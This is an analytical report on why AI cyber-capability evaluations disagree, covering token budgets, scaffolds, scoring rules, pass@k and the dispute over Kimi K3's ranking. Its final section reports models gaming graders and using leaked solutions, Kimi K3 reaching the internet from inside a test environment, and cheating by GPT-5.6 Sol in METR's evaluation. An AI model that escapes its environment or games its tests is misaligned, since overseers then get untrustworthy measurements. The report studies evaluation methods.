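Whether to compare an open-weight model with filtered or unfiltered closed models depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how long it has before today's best hacking ability is freely available should use the unfiltered ones. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare. The unfiltered score also matters to anyone worried that attackers will bypass a closed model's filters or steal its weights. But a government that wants to know whether a new open-weight release gives criminals something they couldn't already buy should compare it with the filtered public versions. In that comparison, an open-weight model can add a lot of risk even if it is months behind in skill.

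It is a mistake to compare a filtered closed model with an open-weight one and describe the result as a gap in skill, because the comparison tends to make the open-weight developer look more advanced than it is.

### Where the model runs

The last detail missing from a product name is where the model was hosted. A tester can send tasks to the developer's own service, rent the model from another company, or download the weights and run them. CAISI downloaded and ran GLM-5.2 itself, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service or another company's could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If a service added filters, for example, a test through it would understate what an attacker with a private copy could do. Irregular also hosted GLM-5.2 itself, and AISI did not use the developers' own services for open-weight models.

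A tester who hosts a model has to decide how precisely to store its parameters. CAISI tested a copy of GLM-5.2 compressed by *quantization*, which saves memory by rounding each parameter slightly. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion parameters, so the full 16-bit version takes up around 1.5 terabytes and the 8-bit version, known as FP8, about half that. CAISI chose FP8 to match Z.ai's own service, which suits a test of the model as people actually run it. A well-funded attacker could run the 16-bit version, which would be slightly better than the copy CAISI tested if rounding does any harm.

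CAISI checked its copy of GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Comparing its scores with Z.ai's would catch a serious fault, such as a wrong setting that garbles the model's answers, but would detect small losses less reliably. CAISI's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so a drop of 2 or 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance. Neither benchmark resembles an attack. A science question needs one answer, while an ExploitBench run can take 300 messages, and small errors early in a long run could in principle disrupt everything that follows.

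CAISI could not have done the same check on a cyber benchmark, because Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2. AISI and Irregular, using separate installations, also placed the model near Opus 4.6 on short tasks. This is better evidence that CAISI's copy worked properly, because a badly configured copy would probably have stood out. But neither AISI nor Irregular says which precision it used, and if all three evaluators ran FP8, their agreement isn't evidence about whether the 16-bit version is better. Running the same exploit tasks on both versions, with identical tools and budgets, would answer that.

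## How hard the tester tries: tools, budgets and attempts

Two testers can run the same copy of a model, with the same filters, and still get different scores because one of them tries harder to make it succeed. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the best performance anyone could get from a model on a test and the performance a tester measured:

elicitation gap = best achievable performance − measured performance

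Suppose a model could solve 70 of 100 tasks with ideal tools and plenty of time, but a tester records 50. The score is 20 points too low, but in practice nobody knows the 70. If the tester improves the set-up and then records 60, they learn that the first score was at least 10 points too low, but not how far the new one still falls short. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether further engineering would get the model to solve more tasks.

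How far a score understates a model's capability varies between models and between testers, so a ranking can partly reflect which models had the better set-up. If every score were 20 points too low, the models would still be in the right order.

### What the tester controls

The scaffold determines which tools a model has and how much of its earlier work it can retain. A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and a long attack fills it. Many scaffolds then use *compaction*, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by AISI staff, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among the models it tested. If the summary omits a password the model found earlier, the attack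 may fail, so a model that summarises badly will do worse with compaction than with a scaffold that keeps better notes for it.

Prompts include the opening instructions and whatever the tester tells the model after a failed answer. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit after a message inviting them to refine their answer or try something different. Scores rose on all five, by 6 to 17 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, resubmission added 9 points when the models didn't know whether their answers were right and 25 points when they did. In its cyber tests, AISI tells the model when it has succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked.

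The token budget determines when a run stops. The tester can also tune the rest of the setup to one model, for example by rewriting the tool descriptions in the style it handles best. CAISI did a little of this for GLM-5.2 by using the settings Z.ai recommends, including the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is. The more a tester tunes the setup for one model, the less that model's score can be compared with the scores of models tested without such tuning.

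### What a larger budget changes

The effect of the budget is easier to measure than the effect of the scaffold, because testers can see from one long run what a shorter run would have achieved. AISI and Irregular relied on this in an experiment published in March 2026 and described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one message from the model and the response from its tools. These limits were 10 to 50 times the usual ones. The testers then counted how many attempts had succeeded by each point up to the limit.

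Success rates kept rising as AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. The models solved about 8% of its tasks only with the higher limit, and newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of this came from the models and how much from the scaffold, which used compaction to make such long runs possible.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, it described a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the 25-point gain works out to about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. Testers will therefore usually stop because of the cost, while the score is still rising.

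McFadyen and colleagues checked whether AISI's cyber curves had flattened by the time the runs ended. They used data from ten models on 71 CTF tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, and from five models on AISI's TLO range, with a limit of 100 million. For each model they compared the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

growth at the limit = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

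Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this gives the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase in tokens if it kept improving at the same rate. A curve counted as still rising if the result was at least 1 point. All ten models passed on the CTF tasks, and three of the five passed on TLO. The threshold is low, since a model that only just passes would gain about 0.3 points from a doubled budget, which hardly matters when comparing two models. The other two models on TLO had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 seemingly because it had reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the steps.

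Extra tokens help little on some benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, nearly doubling a typical published budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. A model can check an exploit by running it, so differences in token budgets are a more plausible cause of disagreement about cyber skill than about medical knowledge.

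The same AISI article shows how a token budget can change the main result. AISI often summarises a model's cyber ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the best models' horizons rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

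The 14-hour figure is shaky. In May, AISI said that the longest task in its suite would take an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure is longer than any task the models attempted. The direction of the change is much better supported, because longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. An agent typically uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour. No model that AISI tested completed TLO with less than 30 million tokens, so a tester with a limit of 10 million would have reported that none of them could complete it.

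Splitting a token budget among several attempts can give different results from spending it on one long attempt. AISI gave models five attempts of 2.5 million tokens on each narrow task, or 12.5 million in all, but a solution that takes 6 million tokens would not fit in any of them. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones on the five non-cyber benchmarks. On TerminalBench, where models use a computer's command line much as a hacker would, ten short runs beat one long run only once the total budget reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs even at the largest budget they tested.

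Even with a 50-million-token limit, AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average, and never more than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800 per model. Irregular proposes choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce five, and ten at $20 produce six. The cost per success is then $20, $10 and about $33, respectively. An attacker with many possible targets would probably choose the $5 limit, while a government that wants to know the most the model can do would have to pay for the $20 limit.

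### Two ways to count tokens

AISI and CAISI publish their budgets, but a reader can't compare them directly.

| Evaluator | Test | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 narrow tasks | 2.5 million tokens |
| AISI | Full set of 96 narrow tasks | 50 million tokens |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | 100 million tokens |
| CAISI | CTF-Archive | 1 million weighted tokens |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 300 messages from the model |

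The main difference is in how they count text that the model reads more than once. A model keeps no memory between messages, so the scaffold sends it the whole conversation again at every turn. The company running the model can *cache* its processing of the earlier part, which makes rereading much cheaper than reading something new. CAISI allows for this by giving each kind of token a different weight:

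weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

*Output* is what the model writes, *unique input* is text it reads for the first time, and *total input* counts text every time the model reads it. An input token therefore adds 0.25 to the count the first time the model reads it (0.23 + 0.02) and 0.02 each time after that. CAISI doesn't explain the weights, but they resemble commercial prices, which are highest for output and lowest for cached text.

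Take an invented run in which a model writes 0.5 million tokens and reads 1 million new ones, with a total input of 99.5 million because of all the rereading. A raw count gives 0.5 + 99.5 = 100 million tokens. CAISI's formula gives:

0.5 + (0.23 × 1) + (0.02 × 99.5) = 0.5 + 0.23 + 1.99 = 2.72 million

The same run would use up AISI's entire range budget if AISI counts all rereading in full, but CAISI would count it as only about 2.7 million.

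The choice between raw and weighted tokens can even reverse which of two budgets looks more generous. In a hypothetical run, each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 300 written by the model and 700 returned by its tools, and the scaffold never compacts it. By turn 70 the model would have read about 2.5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats, and a raw limit of 2.5 million would end the run. CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens, though a smaller number, would last for about 290 turns, roughly four times as many.

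AISI seems to count text in full each time a model rereads it. McFadyen and colleagues define their budgets to include all input, output and reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while thinking), with no discount for cached text. AISI's costs also suggest this. AISI reported that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices. Anthropic's list price for those models was $5 per million tokens of new input, so 100 million new tokens would have cost at least $500. Most of the tokens must have been cached text, which was much cheaper. At $25 per million output tokens, $85 would buy 3.4 million, so if CAISI's weights track prices, a full AISI range run equals roughly 3 or 4 million weighted tokens.

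On ExploitBench, CAISI limits a model to 300 messages, however long it thinks before each one. A model that works in many small steps therefore reaches the limit sooner than one that does more in each message.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Budget accounting became a subject of public argument in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint preliminary assessment that the two government bodies published on 23 July, placed K3 above GLM-5.2 but "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models".

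| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the point of arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on TLO, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. *Arbitrary code execution*, the most serious outcome on ExploitBench, means the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 also completed TLO in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the strongest closed models. That result alone is weak evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. The gap of more than 11 steps in the averages is harder to attribute to chance.

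UK AISI and CAISI ran only a few tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they rated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. They give no budget for that benchmark. CAISI had used 300 messages earlier in July, but the set-up may have changed since then, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that test and 24% in the joint assessment. The earlier score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and the later one presumably has a similar error, so chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. The change could be in the number of messages, for example, or in how the scaffold prompts a model that stops early.

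Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and seemed more impressed. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified solve on CyScenarioBench, the suite of multi-stage attacks on which GLM-5.2 had solved nothing. No publicly evaluated model had solved any of the suite's tasks by the end of 2025, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. Irregular concluded that the gap to the frontier may be shrinking on some long attacks.

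This is compatible with the government result. Irregular also found that the strongest closed models kept a clear lead, and K3 had no verified solves on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of open-ended research on real targets. In both assessments, K3 could occasionally finish a long attack and did better than GLM-5.2. Irregular doesn't say how many attempts K3 made or how many succeeded, so the "first" it reported may be based on a single successful run. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

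Lebovic, whose ten scenarios had favoured GLM-5.1, objected to the government assessment. He suspected that K3 had reached the 100-million-token limit on TLO well before its performance levelled off, because K3 uses many tokens and AISI counts cached text. He considers AISI's 100 million tokens comparable to about 5 million in other evaluations. He would rank K3 above Opus 4.8 and below GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

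He appears to be right about the accounting, and his 5 million is close to the 3 or 4 million weighted tokens that AISI's costs imply. A reader who assumed that K3 had 100 million tokens of new reasoning would have overestimated how hard the testers tried.

AISI applied the same limit to every model, so the count was not necessarily unfair to K3. In the example with a limit of 2.5 million raw tokens, a model that adds 2,000 tokens per turn instead of 1,000 gets about 50 turns instead of 70, so doubling the tokens per turn reduces the number of turns by less than a third. A model that needs many more turns to do the same work would be more disadvantaged, and K3 may be such a model. But the strongest closed models also do better with more tokens, and AISI found that newer models tend to gain the most, so raising the limit for everyone could leave K3 further behind.

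A token limit that was somewhat too low could explain a gap of a few steps between K3 and the leading American models, but is unlikely to explain a gap of eleven. Suppose K3 was still improving when its runs ended, and the last doubling of its budget, from 50 million to 100 million tokens, had taken it from step 15 to step 17. If it kept gaining two steps per doubling, it would need nearly six more doublings, to more than 5 billion tokens, to reach the 28.5 steps that the American models averaged. This is only a rough guide, because the steps aren't equally hard and a model that gets past one difficult step may then complete several easy ones.

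Lebovic's objection is weaker against the ExploitBench result. If the joint assessment kept CAISI's limit of 300 messages, cached text and K3's high token use could not have ended its runs early. A better scaffold might still have helped. But to match the American models, K3 would have to go from no cases of arbitrary code execution to about 20, a far larger change than CAISI's scaffold or prompts are known to have caused.

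AISI's July results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro count against part of the criticism. On narrow tasks, the two models matched the same closed models with a limit of 50 million tokens as with 2.5 million, although AISI cautions about slightly underestimating open-weight models. If the smaller limit had held back the two Chinese models in particular, they should have caught up with stronger closed models when AISI raised it twentyfold, and they did not. The results are good evidence about those two models on short tasks, but little evidence about K3, which AISI had not yet tested this way, or about ranges, where runs are much longer.

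In the same analysis, AISI said it intended to test K3 on the same basis once the weights were public. It doesn't appear to have published that test. UK AISI and CAISI updated their joint assessment on 12 August, but they still describe the results as preliminary and drawn from a selective set of tests. A chart of K3's progress on TLO against tokens used, like those AISI has published for other models, would do much to settle the argument. If K3 had stopped advancing by 60 million tokens, the limit didn't restrict its progress. If it was still advancing at 100 million, Lebovic has a point, and the slope would show how strong that point is.

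### Equal effort or best effort

The K3 dispute stems from a choice every evaluator has to make. A tester can give each model the same tools and budget, or try to get the best performance out of each one.

Unless testers put equal effort into each model, the scores partly measure the testers. If AISI spent two weeks tuning a scaffold for Opus 4.6 and an afternoon on K3, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the models. Testers aiming for best effort also have no clear point at which to stop, since there is always another prompt to try. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models with the same protocol and matched budgets. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token limit for time horizons largely to make models comparable, and accepts that the limit understates what they can do. Without it, the best models also succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon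 for them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit in place, and solved the sixth every time without it.

But identical settings can suit one model better than another. A scaffold that testers developed while working with American models may fit those models best, because the testers fixed the problems they ran into. A small budget favours older and weaker models, because it cuts off stronger ones before they can use their advantage. Best-effort testing also comes closer to what a serious attacker would do. An attacker who has chosen K3 will adjust the tools until K3 works well, and has no reason to do the same for Opus 4.6.

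An equal budget can also mean either equal tokens or equal money. At the prices AISI used, a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester who gave each model the same amount of money could therefore run DeepSeek about 71 times for each Opus run. If DeepSeek had a 2% chance of completing an attack on each run, it would succeed at least once in 71 runs about 76% of the time. The extra runs would not help if the attack included a step DeepSeek was unable to do. That may be the case on TLO, where it got less far on average than Sonnet 4.5, which was itself behind the frontier.

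Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, argues for taking monetary cost into account. He tested models on his ten scenarios with budgets of 5 and 25 million tokens, and took the better of DeepSeek V4-Pro's and GLM-5.1's results on each scenario. Together they matched Opus 4.7, although neither matched it alone. A full pass with DeepSeek cost $3.57, against $129.24 for Opus 4.7. The pair had two tries per scenario, though, and Opus 4.7 might also have improved with a second. Still, an attacker can run both models and keep whichever exploit works, and most evaluations test one model at a time.

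Which approach is better depends on what the result is for. Equal effort is better for estimating how many months open-weight models are behind, preferably with a large budget and the cost of each run published. To decide whether a particular model is dangerous, the evaluator should try seriously to get the best out of it, because a low score from a generic set-up can give false reassurance. The joint K3 assessment used roughly equal effort, which can support its main claim that K3 trailed the American frontier. Its finding that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks is also sound, since one success is enough to show that. But the average of 17 steps should not be treated as the most that K3 could achieve with a determined user.

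## What counts as success: scoring rules, repeated attempts and cheating

After choosing the model, tools and budget, testers must still decide which results count as successes. An exploit that only crashes its target could get no credit, partial credit or full credit. A model might get one attempt or sixteen. It might also find the answer online, in which case passing is weak evidence of the skill being tested. ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon's test of exploit-writing for Chrome's V8 engine, illustrates how much these rules matter, because several groups have published scores for the same models on it but calculated them differently.

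### How ExploitBench awards points

Lee and Brumley (2026) objected in *ExploitBench* that earlier tests treated a crash as a successful exploit. Crashing a program is much easier than taking it over, so models of very different skill can get the same mark on a pass/fail test with a low bar. Their benchmark has 16 flags, each for one thing an exploit can be shown to do, grouped into five tiers, with Tier 1 the highest. V8 has a *sandbox*, a walled-off area of memory that is meant to contain the damage from a bug, and a model must escape it to move from Tier 3 to Tier 2.

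| Tier | What the exploit does | Flags | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Runs the faulty code | 2 | 41 | 41 |
| 4 | Triggers the fault, for example by causing a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 |
| 3 | Gains some control inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 |
| 2 | Gains control outside the sandbox | 5 | 21 | 2 |
| 1 | Takes control of the program | 2 | 18 | 1 |

The last two columns give the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model earned at least one flag in that tier. Each model had three runs per bug, with 300 turns per run, in the same simple scaffold. Tier 1 has one flag for redirecting the program and another for running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview earned both flags on 18 bugs, while GPT-5.5 earned only the first flag, on one bug.

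Software built into V8 grades each exploit, with no human or language model as judge. For the upper tiers, it tests the exploit on a challenge with random values and repeats it three times with the memory rearranged. The exploit must pass all three rounds to earn the flag. A model can submit as many exploits as it likes during a run and keeps every flag it earns.

The two models are equal at Tier 5, but Mythos Preview leads by 1.4 to 1 at Tier 4, 2.7 to 1 at Tier 3 and 10.5 to 1 at Tier 2. Any single score that combines the tiers therefore depends on how much weight each tier gets.

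### Mythos Preview against GPT-5.5

Lee and Brumley also ran the models with AutoNudge, which the paper calls adaptive coaching. AutoNudge sends an automatic reminder when a model has submitted nothing for 50 turns, has used 75% of its turns, or stops early. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* incorrectly describes these reminders as human hints. GPT-5.5 had extra runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

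| Score | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean flags out of 16, AutoNudge on (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | 9.90 | 5.51 | 1.8 |
| Mean flags out of 16, AutoNudge off (GPT-5.5 in Codex) | 9.55 | 4.30 | 2.2 |
| Bugs taken to full code execution, all configurations | 21 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Bugs taken to full code execution, shared scaffold, AutoNudge off | 18 | 0 | None |
| CAISI's version, share of available flags | 57.2% | 40.7% | 1.4 |

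Mythos Preview leads on every row of the leaderboard, but a reader could use the same leaderboard to describe GPT-5.5 as either more than half as good or about a tenth as good.

The 10.5 is the least reliable of these ratios. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview, explain that the model's 21 successes come from runs with and without AutoNudge combined, so it had about six attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 had about twelve attempts per bug over its four configurations, but both of its successes came in Codex. One more success for GPT-5.5 would have cut the ratio to 7, and one fewer would have doubled it to 21. Lee and Brumley's paper coincidentally includes the same two numbers, 21 and 2, but there they are the number of bugs on which each model reached Tier 2, a lesser achievement.

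The ratio of mean flags is also misleading, because it includes two Tier 5 flags that models get with almost no effort. ExploitBench gives them the patch, which shows which lines were faulty. Without those two flags, the means are about 7.9 and 3.5, and the ratio is 2.3 instead of 1.8. Those flags also make weak models look better than they are. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's version, which is about 3.4 flags per bug if all 16 are available, and two of those are probably for reaching the faulty code.

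CAISI's ratio is smaller because Mythos Preview scored lower, and GPT-5.5 higher, in its tests than on the public leaderboard. The leaderboard, reproduced in Lee and Brumley's *Real exploitation is a ladder*, gives the two models 69% and 34% in the shared scaffold with AutoNudge on. CAISI's scores came from its own implementation, also with AutoNudge on.

They may score full code execution differently, which could explain part of this. The leaderboard gives a run all 16 points once the model achieves full code execution, even if it skipped some lower flags. CAISI says it reports the percentage of available flags captured. If CAISI gives no such bonus, a run that went straight to code execution after earning 11 flags would score 11 in its version and 16 on the leaderboard. That would lower Mythos Preview's score and barely affect GPT-5.5's. The scoring difference can't explain why GPT-5.5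 did better in CAISI's version. The scaffold is a more likely cause of that.

Two other tests also put the models closer together. On *ExploitGym*, a multi-university benchmark of 898 known flaws, Mythos Preview got credit for working exploits of 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 for 120, a ratio of 1.3. On CAISI's CTF tasks, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%, but the 4.9-point difference has a standard error of about 3.9 points and could easily be due to chance.

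On ExploitBench, turning on AutoNudge can change which model comes second to Mythos Preview. Without it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Tier 3 on 16 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 13. With it, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8. Lee and Brumley report that service failures ended about three times as many of Gemini's runs early when AutoNudge was on, so Gemini's fall may have little to do with how well it writes exploits.

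Reporting errors add to the confusion. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, wrote that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half of the bugs. The paper reports that it did so on two of 41 with the shared scaffold, and the leaderboard lists ten for its best configuration. Mythos Preview's result was close to half, so Bugcrowd may have confused the two models.

The count of full code executions is the better measure of whether a model can already take over a hardened program, while the mean number of flags per bug is better for tracking progress. A model that improved from two flags per bug to seven would still have no code executions, but it would be much more useful to a skilled attacker who could complete the exploit.

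### Why GLM-5.2 has two scores

Neither CAISI's own report nor its joint report with AISI explains why GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% to 24% within about two weeks.

Chance could explain the gap, but that is unlikely. The 24% is rounded, so the real gap could be as small as 2.1 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

A change in how CAISI scored unfinished runs could explain the change in GLM-5.2's score. A bonus for full code execution can't be the reason, because GLM-5.2 never achieved it. Generality Labs' *ExploitBench*, another version of the benchmark written with AISI's Inspect software, records an error by default when a model never submits an exploit, but testers can set it to record zero flags instead. Suppose a model averages four of the 16 flags in 36 runs and submits nothing in five others. Its score is 25% if the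 tester leaves out the five runs and 22% if the tester counts them as zeros. That difference is about the size of the change in GLM-5.2's score, but there is no evidence that CAISI made this switch.

The unexplained gap doesn't affect the joint report's finding that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, since both scores come from the same report. But anyone who took GLM-5.2's score from the first report and K3's from the second would put K3's lead at almost 11 points instead of 8.

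### One attempt or many

The chance that a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), and a tester could honestly report either number.

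OpenAI has reported some of its cyber results as pass@12 or pass@16, while many other testers report pass@1. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a pass@12 of about 46% and a pass@16 of about 56%. It would look stronger than another model with a pass@1 of 30%, although the other model is six times as likely to succeed on any one attempt.

The formula works for one task, but it can mislead when *p* is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on one task and never on another, so its average is 30%. For ten attempts, the formula gives a success rate of 97%. The true average is about 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second task.

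On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview got out of the sandbox in 41 of its 123 runs without AutoNudge, or one in three. If every bug had been equally hard, three runs per bug would have given it at least one success on about 70% of the bugs. It succeeded on only 51%, because its successes were concentrated on the same bugs. Counting bugs instead of runs didn't change the order of the models, but it narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in sandbox escapes from 41–2 to 21–2.

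Lee and Brumley's headline results combine the flags from all three runs, which is a more lenient rule than pass@3. If a model earns flags A and B in one run and C in another, it gets credit for all three, even though no single run earned all three. The leaderboard's mean score avoids this by averaging the runs.

Which number to use depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Someone writing an exploit for Chrome can test it on their own computer, where nobody else sees the failures. A Mythos Preview run cost about $204 on average, so three runs at one bug would cost about $600. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of a V8 bug of this kind. Pass@k with a fairly large *k* describes this attacker well, provided they can tell which attempt worked.

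Pass@1 is closer to the situation of an attacker inside a company's network, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm and end the operation. It also matters to people who want to use a model without checking its work. An attacker with a thousand companies to target is somewhere in between, because they may get only one attempt at each but would still break into about 50 at a success rate of 5%.

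### How much ten attempts can show

AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones gave 3 successes in 10 attempts and then, with a newer checkpoint, 6 in 10. The success rate doubled, but so few attempts leave a wide range of possible true rates. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate that range. For an observed success rate *p̂* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is:

(*p̂* + z²/2n ± z√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

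For 3 out of 10, this gives about 11% to 60%, and for 6 out of 10, about 31% to 83%. The two ranges overlap a good deal. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would appear about 37% of the time if both checkpoints were equally good. These results alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better. Most of the evidence that it is comes from other tests.

AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. That would cost about $3,400 per checkpoint at the $85 per run measured with Opus 4.6. Partial scores are a cheaper way to learn more from each run, because two models that each complete the attack three times in ten may still differ clearly in the average number of steps they reach.

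Margins of error on partial scores need care, though. CAISI gives Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score as 57.2% with a standard error of 1.1 points. It doesn't explain how it calculated this, but the number matches a simple method that treats every flag as a separate coin toss. Three runs at 41 bugs with 16 flags each make 1,968 flags:

√(0.572 × 0.428 / 1,968) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 points

The same calculation reproduces the published errors for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2. But flags are not independent, because a model that gets out of the sandbox on one bug usually earns several flags. On the public leaderboard, Mythos Preview's average ranges from 2 flags on some bugs to 16 on others. With that much variation among only 41 bugs, the standard error for predicting its score on other V8 bugs would be about 4 points. An error of that size would not explain Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in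 CAISI's test, but it could account for GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.8 (40.7% to 38.1%).

### When a model cheats

A model can also pass a test without showing the skill it is meant to measure. In a research post on cheating in agent evaluations, CAISI distinguishes two ways this happens. In *solution contamination*, the model obtains the answer, for example by finding a published walkthrough of a CTF challenge. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. CAISI found examples of both in its own logs, including models that crashed a server with a generic overload attack when the task was to exploit a particular flaw.

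ddkang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, gives a strict rule for such cases. A task should count as complete if and only if the model demonstrated the required capability. CVE-Bench tests attacks on web applications, and CAISI uses results from it in its combined cyber scores.

Kimi K3 broke this rule in one of AISI's test environments, which Frontier Security was running. The model reached the internet from inside the environment and found a solution online, so that run doesn't show whether K3 could carry out the attack by itself. Cheating matters more in assessing K3 than the strongest closed models, because K3 has few successes on long attacks. Its single completed run on The Last Ones is good evidence only if someone has checked how the model completed it.

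Evaluators have reasonable grounds for not simply discarding such runs. Real attackers routinely look up published solutions online, so a model that does the same is behaving as it would if an attacker were using it. Escaping an environment that the tester believed was closed may also be a hacking skill, and arguably a more worrying one than the skill under test. It is less worrying if the model used a connection that someone left open by mistake, because that takes much less skill than breaking through a working barrier.

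But the run still doesn't count as a success on the original task. A published solution exists for the exercise but probably not for a particular company's network, so the model's pass isn't evidence of how it would do there. The tester should record the escape as a separate finding and describe what the model did.

Scoring a cheat as a failure can also be wrong, because a model that takes a shortcut early in a run never shows whether it could have done the task honestly. METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task AI models can complete, had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate of the model's time horizon on software tasks ranged from 11.3 hours (about a day and a half of an expert's work) to more than 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks), depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheats as successes can only raise the estimate, so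 the true horizon is probably between the two, but the higher figure is more than 20 times the lower. By comparison, a twentyfold increase in AISI's token budget raised the best models' cyber time horizons about sevenfold.

Some cases are harder to classify as cheating. ExploitGym gives a model a particular flaw to exploit and a flag to capture, then uses a language model to judge whether the exploit used that flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them using the given flaw. The older Opus 4.6 captured 36 flags, 15 of them using the given flaw. Mythos Preview therefore captured about ten times as many flags as Opus 4.6 if only intended solutions count, and about six times as many if every captured flag counts.

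An attacker doesn't care which flaw lets them in, so the higher counts are arguably better evidence of what the models could do to a real system. However, some of the unintended routes may exist only because ExploitGym turns off several security protections by default. A defender deciding how quickly to install a patch needs to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw it is given, and the lower counts are better evidence of that. Cheng and colleagues publish both counts, so readers can use the one that fits their question.

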